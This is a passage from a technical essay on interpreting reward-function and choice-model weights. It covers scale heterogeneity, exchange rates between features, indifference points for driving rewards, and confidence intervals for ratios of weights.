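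4. If step 3 does not reject equality, test whether the scales are equal by fixing the relative scale at 1. The log-likelihood falls to −10,941.14, and twice the loss is 24.2. With one degree of freedom the threshold is 3.84, so the test rejects equal scales.

If step 3 does reject equality, the procedure stops there, because the groups have no common weights from which to calculate a relative scale.

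Davis and colleagues gave group A preferences on all four features and made group B indifferent to two of them. Group B's choices were so noisy that the data could not show this difference. The analysis therefore wrongly found that both groups have the same preferences, with group B choosing less consistently.

A second example uses real answers from 318 people about projects to offset damage to marine wildlife. Davis and colleagues separated out 68 people who seemed to have answered at random. The test did not reject the hypothesis that these people had the same preferences as the rest (p = 0.08), with a relative scale of about 0.00000002. Multiplying any weights by almost zero gives random choices, so people who answer at random can appear to have the same preferences as anyone else.

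Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of equal preferences when one group is very noisy. Reporting only one group's weights hides this. All four simulated weights are statistically significant on group A's scale, but only two are on group B's. Davis, Kragt and Burton (2020), in *Scale heterogeneity and its implications for discrete choice analysis*, also show that reported weights depend on arbitrary normalization choices. The 2016 paper recommends reporting the scale factors and the rescaled weights for every group.

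Even with unlimited data, "equal preferences" in this test means equal exchange rates. Ana and Ben would pass with a relative scale of 2. That factor of 2 could reflect a difference in consistency, or Ben's preferences could be twice as strong.

### When the exchange rates differ

A difference in scale multiplies every weight by the same factor, so readers can often see without a formal test when scale doesn't fully explain the difference between two sets of weights. In *A Comparison of Elasticities Derived from Multinomial Logit, Nested Logit and Heteroscedastic*, Hensher and Louviere estimated one set of weights from Australian commuters' hypothetical choices and another from their real choices. The table gives three of the weights without their minus signs.

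| Feature | Hypothetical choices | Real choices | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, per dollar | 0.548 | 0.470 | 1.2 |
| Time on public transport, per minute | 0.075 | 0.010 | 7.8 |
| Time getting to and from it, per minute | 0.029 | 0.059 | 0.5 |

If the two sets of weights differed only in scale, the three ratios would be equal apart from sampling error. Instead, a minute on the bus or train outweighs a minute spent getting to and from it in the hypothetical choices, but weighs less in the real ones. The estimate of 0.010 is imprecise, but raising it by two standard errors would still leave a ratio of about 3.3.

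In one of their models, Hensher and Louviere combined the datasets by fixing the cost and time weights at their hypothetical values and estimating a relative scale of 0.475. A relative scale can always be calculated this way, so the estimate does not show that the two datasets reflect the same preferences.

### The dispute over scale within a population

Swait and Louviere's test compares groups that the researcher has already identified. Other researchers have tried to measure how much scale varies from person to person within one population. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, compared three main models on ten datasets, which covered choices about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards:

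- In the mixed logit model, each person has their own weights, which the researchers draw from a normal distribution.
- In the scale model, everyone has the same exchange rates, but all of a person's weights are larger or smaller together.
- The generalized model combines both kinds of variation.

With ten features, describing how normally distributed weights vary together takes 55 numbers, while the much simpler scale model needs one. On two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters, the generalized model did best on seven datasets and the scale model on three. On a third criterion, with a smaller penalty, mixed logit did slightly better on the two charge card datasets.

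Fiebig and colleagues found that including scale helped describe people who decide almost entirely on one feature and people who choose almost at random. They acknowledged that a difference in scale is indistinguishable from a proportional difference in all the weights.

Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, replied that the better fit did not show that people differ in consistency. Multiplying normally distributed weights by a random scale gives a more flexible distribution, which may fit better whatever the cause of the variation. They tested this on 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between routes differing in time and cost. They used both normal and lognormal weights (a lognormal variable is one whose logarithm is normal). The models in the table allow the time and cost weights to be correlated.

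| Distribution of weights | Log-likelihood without a separate scale | With a separate scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −9,653.97 | −9,347.30 | 306.67 |
| Lognormal | −9,326.70 | −9,323.86 | 2.84 |

Adding a scale that varied between people greatly improved the fit when the weights were normally distributed, but barely improved it when they were lognormal. The product of two lognormal variables is itself lognormal, so a separate scale adds nothing to the lognormal model. Hess and Rose attribute the small remaining gain to simulation error.

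Another pair of their models fits the same data with opposite assumptions. In one, people's time and cost weights vary independently, apart from a shared scale. The other has no separate scale, but people with a large time weight also tend to have a large cost weight. Both models have five parameters, and they fit almost equally well, with log-likelihoods of −9,326.45 and −9,326.70. We therefore can't tell from the choices whether some people choose more consistently or whether some care more about both time and money.

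Assumptions about scale can also distort exchange rates. When Hess and Rose gave everyone the same weights, an hour of travel was worth 37.91 Danish kroner. When they let people differ, but only in scale, the figure fell to 8.65. Neither model let exchange rates differ between people, and the models that allowed this fitted far better.

Later work supports Hess and Rose. Hess and Train extended the argument to the other common models, including those that sort people into a few classes. In their example, a study of appliance buyers, the weights on rebates and cheap loans have a correlation of 0.3. Some buyers may like both incentives, others may want a rebate because they dislike borrowing, and some may be more consistent in their choices. This correlation combines all three effects, and no model can separate them. Training slides from the Choice Modelling Academy's *Day 2 Session 2 B Mixed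 Logit* (2025) treat this as settled, saying that models can allow for scale differences but "of course cannot disentangle" them.

The result from the ten datasets therefore still shows which models fit well, but it does not measure consistency. Hess and Rose make an exception for models that use other information about scale, such as a separate measure of how engaged each person was, though they warn that these can also pick up unrelated differences.

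Many applied studies do not account for scale. Wright, Vass and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for scale heterogeneity in healthcare-related discrete choice experiments*, found 278 health studies that compared groups' preferences, of which only 18 used a formal method to account for scale. Of the studies that tested for scale differences, 65% found them, but some used the generalized model, which cannot separate scale from preferences. *Taste or Scale?* (2026) was still warning health researchers that differences in consistency can look like differences in preference.

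### Choosing a common reference feature

Normalizing each person's weights removes the overall difference in scale, so Ana and Ben would get identical weights under any of the usual rules. Normalized weights are harder to compare when exchange rates also differ. Suppose a third customer, Cara, has weights of 0.08 per second, 0.1 per kJ and 0.5 per jolt. Each cell below lists the weights for time, energy and jolts.

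| Rule | Ana | Cara | How Cara seems to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (β = 1 for both) | 0.02, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.08, 0.1, 0.5 | cares more about time |
| Weights sum to 1 | 0.03, 0.16, 0.81 | 0.12, 0.15, 0.74 | cares more about time, slightly less about the rest |
| Time weight fixed at 1 | 1, 5, 25 | 1, 1.25, 6.25 | cares less about energy and jolts |
| Jolt weight fixed at 1 | 0.04, 0.2, 1 | 0.16, 0.2, 1 | cares more about time |

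Ana and Cara agree that a jolt is as bad as 5 kJ, yet the jolt weight is 81% of Ana's total and 74% of Cara's. The percentages differ only because Cara's larger time weight takes up more of the total.

With time as the reference feature, avoiding a jolt is worth 25 seconds to Ana and 6.25 seconds to Cara. These exchange rates are correct and can legitimately be compared, and they show that Cara will accept less delay to avoid a jolt. But we can't tell from them whether Cara cares less about jolts or more about time, because both explanations give the same probabilities for every answer. Cara might have a β of 1 and value time four times as much as Ana does. Or Cara might have a β of 4 and weights of 0.02 for time, 0.025 for energy and 0.125 for jolts, which means valuing time exactly as Ana does and caring a quarter as much about energy and jolts.

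Ana and Cara agree on how to trade energy against jolts, but that doesn't show that they care equally about either. One of them could care less about both the robot's running costs and its cargo, by the same factor. Their agreement is therefore no reason to prefer the explanation in which only one weight differs.

Tully, Bernsten and colleagues (2020), in *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, asked about 1,000 people in Scotland and a similar number in Sweden to choose between ways of using linked personal records for research. They needed a reference feature to estimate the relative scale of the two countries' weights, so they assumed that people in both countries cared equally about the purpose of the research. They chose this feature because its weights did not differ significantly between the countries in a model that gave both countries the same scale. This choice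 partly determines the result, because a feature chosen this way will tend to produce a relative scale near 1.

Tully and colleagues found that the two countries' preferences were mostly alike, except that who oversees the research mattered less in Scotland. If they had assumed instead that both countries cared equally about oversight, the other features would have seemed to matter more in Scotland. They also predicted that 85.7% of people in Sweden and 82.4% in Scotland would accept a typical use of the records. Such predictions don't require a reference feature, because they depend only on the product of scale and weights.

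Money is a common reference for comparing weights, but a dollar may matter more to one person than to another. A model can also estimate exchange rates with money directly. The scale cancels out of each person's exchange rates, but Hess and Train point out that it remains in the price weight. People with a larger price weight may be poorer or may choose more consistently.

### Averages across people

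Averaging customers' fitted weights to get one reward for all of them gives more influence to customers who choose more consistently. The averages for Ana and Cara are 0.05 for time and 0.5 for jolts, which makes a jolt worth 10 seconds. If Cara became twice as consistent, with the same preferences, Cara's fitted weights would double and the exchange rate from the averaged weights would fall to 8.3 seconds per jolt.

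Averaging the exchange rates avoids this, but the result depends on whether the rates are in seconds per jolt or jolts per second. The average of 25 and 6.25 seconds per jolt is 15.6. In jolts per second, the same rates are 0.04 and 0.16, and their average of 0.1 makes a jolt worth 10 seconds. The geometric mean makes a jolt worth 12.5 seconds in either unit.

A customer who barely cares about the reference feature has very large exchange rates and can dominate the average. Hess and Train note that if a model gives price weights a normal distribution, which includes values around zero, the average amount people would pay for a feature is undefined. They recommend a distribution that keeps the price weight on one side of zero.

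### Comparisons in robot learning

In Wu and colleagues' roundabout study, the weight on jerk is about 52 times smaller in merging than in free driving. The reference feature is longitudinal acceleration, which has a weight of 1 in both. The drop could mean that merging drivers care less about jerk or more about acceleration. If deviation from the speed limit is the reference, the weight on jerk falls from 2.6 in free driving to 0.07 in merging, about 38 times smaller. Jerk therefore counts for less in merging relative to both features.

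This comparison assumes the features have the same units in both situations. If Wu and colleagues calculated each feature's maximum separately for free driving and merging, the units differ and the weights need converting first. Their penalty on large weights may also have affected the two sets differently. Each set describes many drivers together, so the comparison cannot show that any individual driver's priorities change when merging.

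Across Abbeel and Ng's five driving styles, only the exchange rates between features can be compared, and only where the demonstrations determine them. Because the weight vectors have a fixed length, they don't show how strongly or how consistently the driver pursued each style.

Because the seven participants in the study by Ghosal and colleagues followed known rewards, differences in their fitted β would reflect how consistently each one followed the instructions, not what each one valued. Freedman and colleagues assume that the professors in their paper share the same relevance scores, so there are no differences in preference to compare.

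## When is it legitimate to compare weight magnitudes?

"Jolts matter most to this customer" could mean several things, and weights support some of them better than others. The table lists six claims that are more precise, all about the delivery robot's weights of −0.02 per second, −0.1 per kJ and −0.5 per jolt. Comparisons between people need the further conditions described in the previous section.

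| Claim | Example | What it needs | What invalidates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a weight | More jolts make a trip worse | A method that allows either sign, and an interval that excludes zero | A rule that fixes the sign, or a missing feature that tends to accompany jolts |
| Exchange rate | One jolt is as bad as 25 seconds | Both units, and a denominator clearly different from zero | A penalty, fixed length or prior that distorted the ratio |
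| Ranking in a shared unit | A minute of waiting is worse than a minute of driving | The same unit and the same way of counting | Normalizing the two features by different numbers |
| Weight times a stated change | Two more jolts are worse than 30 more seconds | The size of both changes | Changes far outside the data, or a reward that is not really linear |
| Contribution to a difference between two trips | Trip B beats trip A because the time saved outweighs the extra jolt | The feature values of both trips | Treating the result as true of other pairs of trips |
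| Size of the whole weight vector | This customer has strong preferences | β, or one weight, known from other evidence | A conventional β or a fixed length |

The middle four claims rely on ratios of weights, so anything that distorts the ratios affects all four. None of them depends on the choice of units, as long as the reader knows which units were used.

### Signs, shared units and stated changes

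Changing a feature's unit doesn't change the sign of its weight, but the sign can still mislead. Daly, Hess and Ortúzar (2023), in *Estimating willingness-to-pay from discrete choice models*, point out that a fitted weight on price can be positive if price rises with quality that the model leaves out, so people seem to prefer higher prices. Daly and colleagues consider this a useful warning that the model needs work, which a designer who forces the weight to be negative would never see.

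Weights on features with the same unit are easier to compare, because changing that unit multiplies both weights by the same number. Even so, a comparison must specify the amount of each feature. *Primary Immune Deficiency*, a survey of 119 people about antibody treatment, measured both infusions and side effects in hours. Going from no side effects to 10 hours of them lowered the fitted value of a treatment by 7.3, and lengthening the infusion from 1 hour to 6 lowered it by 2.8. The study concludes that 10 more hours of side effects were about 2.6 times as important as 5 more hours of infusion. Per hour, the drops are 0.73 and 0.56, a ratio of only 1.3. Both ratios are correct, but it would be wrong to say that side effects are 2.6 times as important as infusion time without giving the number of hours of each.

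According to the same survey, the absolute values of its weights have no direct meaning. Similarly, *Factors influencing oncologists' decisions for germline BRCA testing and adjuvant therapy selection* interprets only the differences between a feature's levels and how the sizes of those differences compare across features.

### Contributions to one decision

We can explain a particular choice by multiplying each weight by the difference between the two trips in that feature. The products add up to the difference in reward.

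| Comparison | Time | Energy | Jolts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B instead of A | +1.0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C instead of B | +1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C instead of A | +2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Time contributes most when the robot chooses between A and B, and energy contributes most when it chooses between B and C. Between A and C, time and energy cancel out, so the extra jolt determines the choice. The customer's preferences are the same in all three rows. Amounts are clearer than percentages here because time's contribution in the last row is four times the size of the total and has the opposite sign.

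Contributions to the difference in reward between two trips have the advantage of not depending on where each feature's scale starts, unlike contributions to a single trip's reward. Trip A's 20 kJ contributes −2.0 if energy is measured from zero, and nothing if min-max scaling makes 20 kJ the new zero. The difference in energy between trips A and C contributes −2.0 either way.

If the method did not constrain the weights and maximized only the probability of the answers, readers can interpret these contributions without knowing the true β, because multiplying them by the assumed β gives changes in the log-odds of a choice.

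A feature's contribution depends on which other features the designers included. Shi and Knox use a diagram of causes and effects to choose a small set of features, and use a cause to represent its effects. Suppose the robot delivers hot meals, and −0.008 of the time weight of −0.020 per second is there because food cools on the way. If the designers add food temperature as a separate feature, the time weight shrinks to −0.012 per second, and the contribution of time to choosing B over A falls from 1.0 to 0.6. Food temperature contributes the other 0.4, so the total stays the same.

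### Events that happen at different rates

Features that are 0 or 1 seem to share a natural unit, one occurrence. Suppose crossing a busy road has a weight of −0.8 and leaving a customer's gate open has a weight of −1.6. The robot crosses a busy road on half its trips and leaves a gate open on one trip in 100.

| Measure | Busy road | Open gate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward lost per occurrence | 0.8 | 1.6 |
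| Average reward lost per trip | 0.4 | 0.016 |
| Weight times standard deviation | 0.4 | 0.16 |

One open gate is twice as bad as one road crossing, but over a month of deliveries, crossings reduce the reward 25 times as much as open gates do. A designer needs the per-event comparison to know which event the customer would rather avoid, and the monthly comparison, along with how far each rate could fall, to decide what to fix. Each feature already runs from 0 to 1, so min-max scaling leaves both weights unchanged and gives the larger weight to the open gate, whereas dividing by the standard deviation gives it to the crossing.

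The weight on the rarer event is also harder to learn. If the designers pick 1,000 random pairs of trips to ask about, and the two events occur independently, about 500 pairs will differ in road crossings but only about 20 will differ in open gates. The standard error of the gate weight would be roughly five times that of the crossing weight.

Sometimes the features count different things. Knox and colleagues describe a published driving reward, from a system called CIRL, that subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle and 100 for overlapping with the oncoming lane. The equal weights do not mean equal concern, because a collision happens once and ends the drive, while the program checks the lane ten times a second. One second in the oncoming lane subtracts 1,000, as much as ten collisions. The reward also adds the car's speed in km/h at every step, so a car going 60 km/h makes up for a collision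 by driving for a sixth of a second.

### Rare catastrophes

Suppose the robot's designers add a weight of −10,000 for hitting a pedestrian. None of the 100 trips in the log includes such a collision, so the feature's range contribution in that log is zero, compared with 2.4 for time. Ranking features by range contribution would put collisions last.

The log is too short to settle this. A hundred trips without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3% per trip. At that rate, collisions would lower the reward by an average of 300 per trip. It is more useful to multiply the weight by a change in probability. A route that raises the risk of a collision by 1 in 10,000 lowers the expected reward by 1, the same as 50 extra seconds. People can more easily discuss whether avoiding that risk is worth 50 extra seconds than whether −10,000 is the right weight.

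Choices among the logged trips could not have produced this weight, because those trips do not differ in collisions. The designers would have to ask people about hypothetical trips or risks. Shi and Knox construct the trajectories in their questions from scratch, so their method could include such cases, although people may find very small probabilities hard to judge.

### From driving rewards to kilometres per collision

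Knox and colleagues read weights in this way in their review of rewards for autonomous driving. They look for an indifference point, the probability at which a reward function gives a certain outcome and a gamble the same score. If the certain outcome has a total reward of G₀, and the gamble leads to a good outcome G₊ with probability p and a bad outcome G₋ otherwise, then

G₀ = pG₊ + (1 − p)G₋, so p = (G₀ − G₋)/(G₊ − G₋)

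For the delivery robot, the certain outcome could be trip A, with a reward of −9.0. The gamble could be a shortcut that gives trip B (−8.5) if a gate is open and trip C (−9.5) if it is shut. The indifference point is a 0.5 probability that the gate is open, so the robot should try the shortcut if the gate is open more than half the time. A customer can judge whether that sounds right without seeing any weights.

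For a car, the certain outcome is to stay parked, the good outcome is a completed drive, and the bad outcome is a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway. Knox and colleagues work through the intersection-crossing reward mentioned earlier, which adds 1 for reaching the other side and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each 0.2-second step. They assume a 20-metre crossing that takes 4 seconds, with a time limit of 20 seconds.

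| Outcome | Steps | Time penalty | Other reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed drive | 20 | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Parked until time runs out | 100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The rest of the calculation takes three steps:

1. The indifference point is p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835.
2. This corresponds to p/(1 − p) = 5.06 completed drives for every crash. The crashed drive covers another half of the route, which makes 5.56 route lengths per collision.
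3. At 0.02 km per route, the car drives 0.11 km per collision.

The reward therefore favours driving over staying parked as long as the car covers more than about 110 metres between collisions.

Only one other reward among the nine that Knox and colleagues could check ranks staying parked above a crash. It comes from the *LeTS-Drive* paper, and its indifference point is 1.02 km per collision. (The total they print for the crashed drive, −515.71, is a slip. The formula gives about −2,342, which leads to 1.02 km.) The other seven rank driving above staying parked even if every drive ends in a crash. One of these seven is for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

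For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far various groups of US drivers travel per collision. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even under the strictest, a car could crash 2,000 times as often and still be acceptable, which implies that the drunk teenager travels about 2,000 km per collision. That figure uses an estimate by Peck and colleagues (2007) that a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more multiplies the crash risk by 37, so sober drivers of that age would travel roughly 75,000 km per collision. The comparison is rough because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police, but the gaps are large enough to allow for considerable error.

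The calculation also shows that a collision penalty can look far too large beside the other weights and still be too small. For the intersection reward, the kilometres per collision equal the collision penalty divided by 90. The penalty would have to be about 180,000 to match the drunk teenager and nearly 7 million to match the sober one, while the reward for getting across is 1.

Designers might object that such a penalty would teach the car never to move. Early in training the car crashes often, so staying parked is its best option. Knox and colleagues reply that the definition of good driving should not depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting training with a car that already drives reasonably well, or using a smaller penalty at first and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

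Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or switching units does not change indifference points, which also work for non-linear rewards. But they depend on the situation as well as the weights. The intersection study also had a version with blocked views and a 60-second limit, in which staying parked carries a penalty of 3 instead of 1. If everything else stays the same, the indifference point falls to 0.05 km, so more than twice as many collisions are acceptable under the same weights. Anyone who quotes an indifference point should therefore describe the outcomes used to calculate it.

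Many published weights were never meant to express priorities. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted the weights or features by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. Of the 19 papers in the wider review, 13 used rewards as hints about how to drive, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane. A large weight on a hint may mean only that it helped a particular algorithm learn. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) still lists the way rewards combine objectives as a limitation of work in this field.

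### Money as the unit of reward

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every feature in a currency, so that designers can add them up without weights. The reward for a drive would be the expected change in net profit for everyone it affects, with non-financial outcomes priced by what people would pay for them. They know of no autonomous driving work that does this, though it is common in tasks such as stock trading. Some of the prices already exist, such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for a statistical life, which agencies use to price small reductions in the risk of death.

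The delivery robot's designers could use this figure. At the earlier price of 1 cent per kilojoule, a second of travel costs 0.2 cents. A one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone costs 1.16 cents, about the same as 6 seconds of travel. Putting the risk in dollars lets the designers compare it directly with the other features, even though no customer ever chose between trips with different risks of death.

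Pricing outcomes in money still requires exchange rates, since each price is one, but people outside the project can compare the prices with those in other studies and dispute them. Some outcomes are hard to price. Knox and colleagues note that the penalties for breaking traffic laws include fines, lost time and possibly prison, with no obvious conversion between them. They also warn against counting the same harm twice, for example by including repair bills both as a separate cost and in the price of a collision. Adding up dollars across people also assumes that a dollar counts equally for everyone, which is a moral choice.

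### Intervals for exchange rates

An exchange rate is a ratio of two estimates, and it becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero. Let a and b be the sizes of the fitted weights on time and jolts, so that the rate is b/a seconds per jolt. Let s_a and s_b be their standard errors, which measure how much each estimate would typically vary between samples of answers, and let s_ab be the covariance of the two estimates.

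The most common approach is the delta method, which treats the ratio as roughly linear near the estimate. It gives

standard error of b/a = (b/a) × √(s_b²/b² + s_a²/a² − 2s_ab/(ab))

and a 95% interval of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The interval is always symmetric and always finite.

Fieller's method, which Gatta, Marcucci and Scaccia (2014), in *Willingness to pay confidence interval estimation methods*, set out for choice models, tests every possible rate r. If r is the true rate, then b − ra should be zero apart from sampling error. The 95% interval contains every r for which

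(b − ra)² ≤ 1.96² × (s_b² − 2r s_ab + r² s_a²)

The table shows the results of both methods for a jolt weight of 0.5 (standard error 0.1) and a time weight of 0.02, with no covariance. The estimated rate is 25 seconds per jolt in every row.

| Standard error of time weight | Time weight divided by its standard error | Delta interval (s) | Fieller interval (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 10 | 14 to 36 | 15 to 37 |
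| 0.008 | 2.5 | 3 to 47 | 12 to 118 |
| 0.0125 | 1.6 | −7 to 57 | above 10, or below −110 |

The two methods nearly agree when the time weight is precisely estimated. In the last row, the time weight is not significantly different from zero. If it were exactly zero, no amount of time saved could make up for a jolt, so the rate has no upper limit. The negative rates describe a customer who prefers longer trips. The delta interval of −7 to 57 is misleadingly narrow because it leaves out most of the rates consistent with the answers.

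Inverting the ratio often helps. The jolt weight in this example is five times its standard error, so it is a safer denominator. In the last row, Fieller's method then gives a bounded interval, from −0.5 to 6.2 jolts per minute saved. This interval contains the same information as the result for the original ratio but is easier to read.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains why unbounded confidence intervals are unavoidable. Any method that always gives a finite interval can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount, unless something rules out denominators near zero. Reporting an exchange rate only when its interval is finite has the same problem. The standard percentile bootstrap does not solve it either. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) shows that this bootstrap behaves like the delta method in large samples, even as the denominator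 approaches zero.

Economists disagree about how serious this is. Carson and Czajkowski (2019), in *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay*, argue that the standard error of such a ratio is undefined, because a normally distributed denominator always has some chance of being arbitrarily close to zero. They propose a formula that forces the weight on cost to have the expected sign. Daly and colleagues answer that the estimates only approach a normal distribution as the sample grows. They also point out that a researcher can rewrite the model to estimate the exchange rate directly, which gives an identical fit and the same standard error as the delta method.

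Daly and colleagues are right that the standard error is usable, but their data show that a symmetric interval can mislead in small samples. They estimated the value of an hour of travel time from 388 people's choices between pairs of Swiss train journeys. They then repeated the analysis with the first 100 people and the first 50, and resampled the participants 200 times in each case. The delta intervals below use their standard errors.

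| People | Estimate (francs per hour) | Delta interval | Resampling interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 388 | 27.2 | 21 to 34 | 22 to 35 |
| 100 | 23.4 | 13 to 34 | 16 to 40 |
| 50 | 34.2 | 7 to 61 | 18 to 95 |

With 50 people, 4 of the 200 resamples gave a cost weight with the wrong sign. Forcing the correct sign made matters worse. It pushed the weight towards zero in those resamples, and the upper limit rose from 95 to 3,176 francs per hour.

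All the methods do well when the denominator is precise, but researchers disagree partly about how often that happens. *A comparison of approaches to estimating confidence intervals* (Hole, 2007) reports simulations in which four methods, including delta and Fieller, were reasonably accurate and gave similar results in most cases. Carson and Czajkowski reply that most such simulations assume a very precise denominator. They cite a rule that the delta method needs a denominator at least 8.75 times its standard error, while Daly and colleagues consider ratios of about 6 to 8 acceptable. Reward learning often relies on a few dozen answers from one person, so Fieller's method is the safer default. An alternative for small samples is to fix the exchange rate at a trial value, refit the other weights, and keep that value in the confidence interval if twice the drop in log-likelihood is below 3.84.

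Methods that treat answers as noiseless have no standard errors. Shi and Knox's method ends with a region of weight vectors that fit every answer, so the natural interval runs from the smallest exchange rate in that region to the largest. None of these intervals accounts for errors in the setup. In the earlier example, a wrong β and a fixed length turned 60 seconds per jolt into 179, and with enough answers the result would be a narrow interval around 179.

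### What to report beside the weights

Readers cannot check most of the claims in the first table from a list of weights alone. A paper can fix this by adding a few lines, as in the example below for the robot's travel time, which has a published min-max weight of −2.4.

| Item | Example | What it allows a reader to do |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and unit | Seconds, added up over the trip | State exchange rates |
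| Range, and the trips it comes from | 200 to 320 seconds in 100 logged trips | Calculate range contributions |
| Normalization constants | Subtract 200, then divide by 120 | Recover the weight of −0.02 per second |
| Constraint | Any sign and any length | See which signs and sizes the method imposed |
| Penalty or prior | L2 penalty of strength 1 on the normalized weights | Judge whether it changed the exchange rates |
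| β | Fixed at 1 | Convert the weights into log-odds |
| Standard errors and covariances | One matrix for all the weights | Calculate an interval for any exchange rate |

Covariances are easy to overlook, but they can change an interval considerably. In the first row of the Fieller table, the standard error of the exchange rate is 5.6 seconds if the two estimates are uncorrelated and 3.4 seconds if their correlation is 0.8. The range of a 0/1 feature is always the same, so the paper should instead report how often the feature equals 1. For tasks with several steps, it should also report the length of a time step, the discount factor and the rules for ending a trip.

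Leaving these details out creates work for others. *Attributes in stated preference elicitation studies on colorectal cancer screening*, a review of what people want from cancer tests, ranked features by multiplying each numerical feature's weight by the feature's range. The reviewers could do this only when a study gave the unit of the weight. When a study left out the reference value, they had to email its authors to ask for it.
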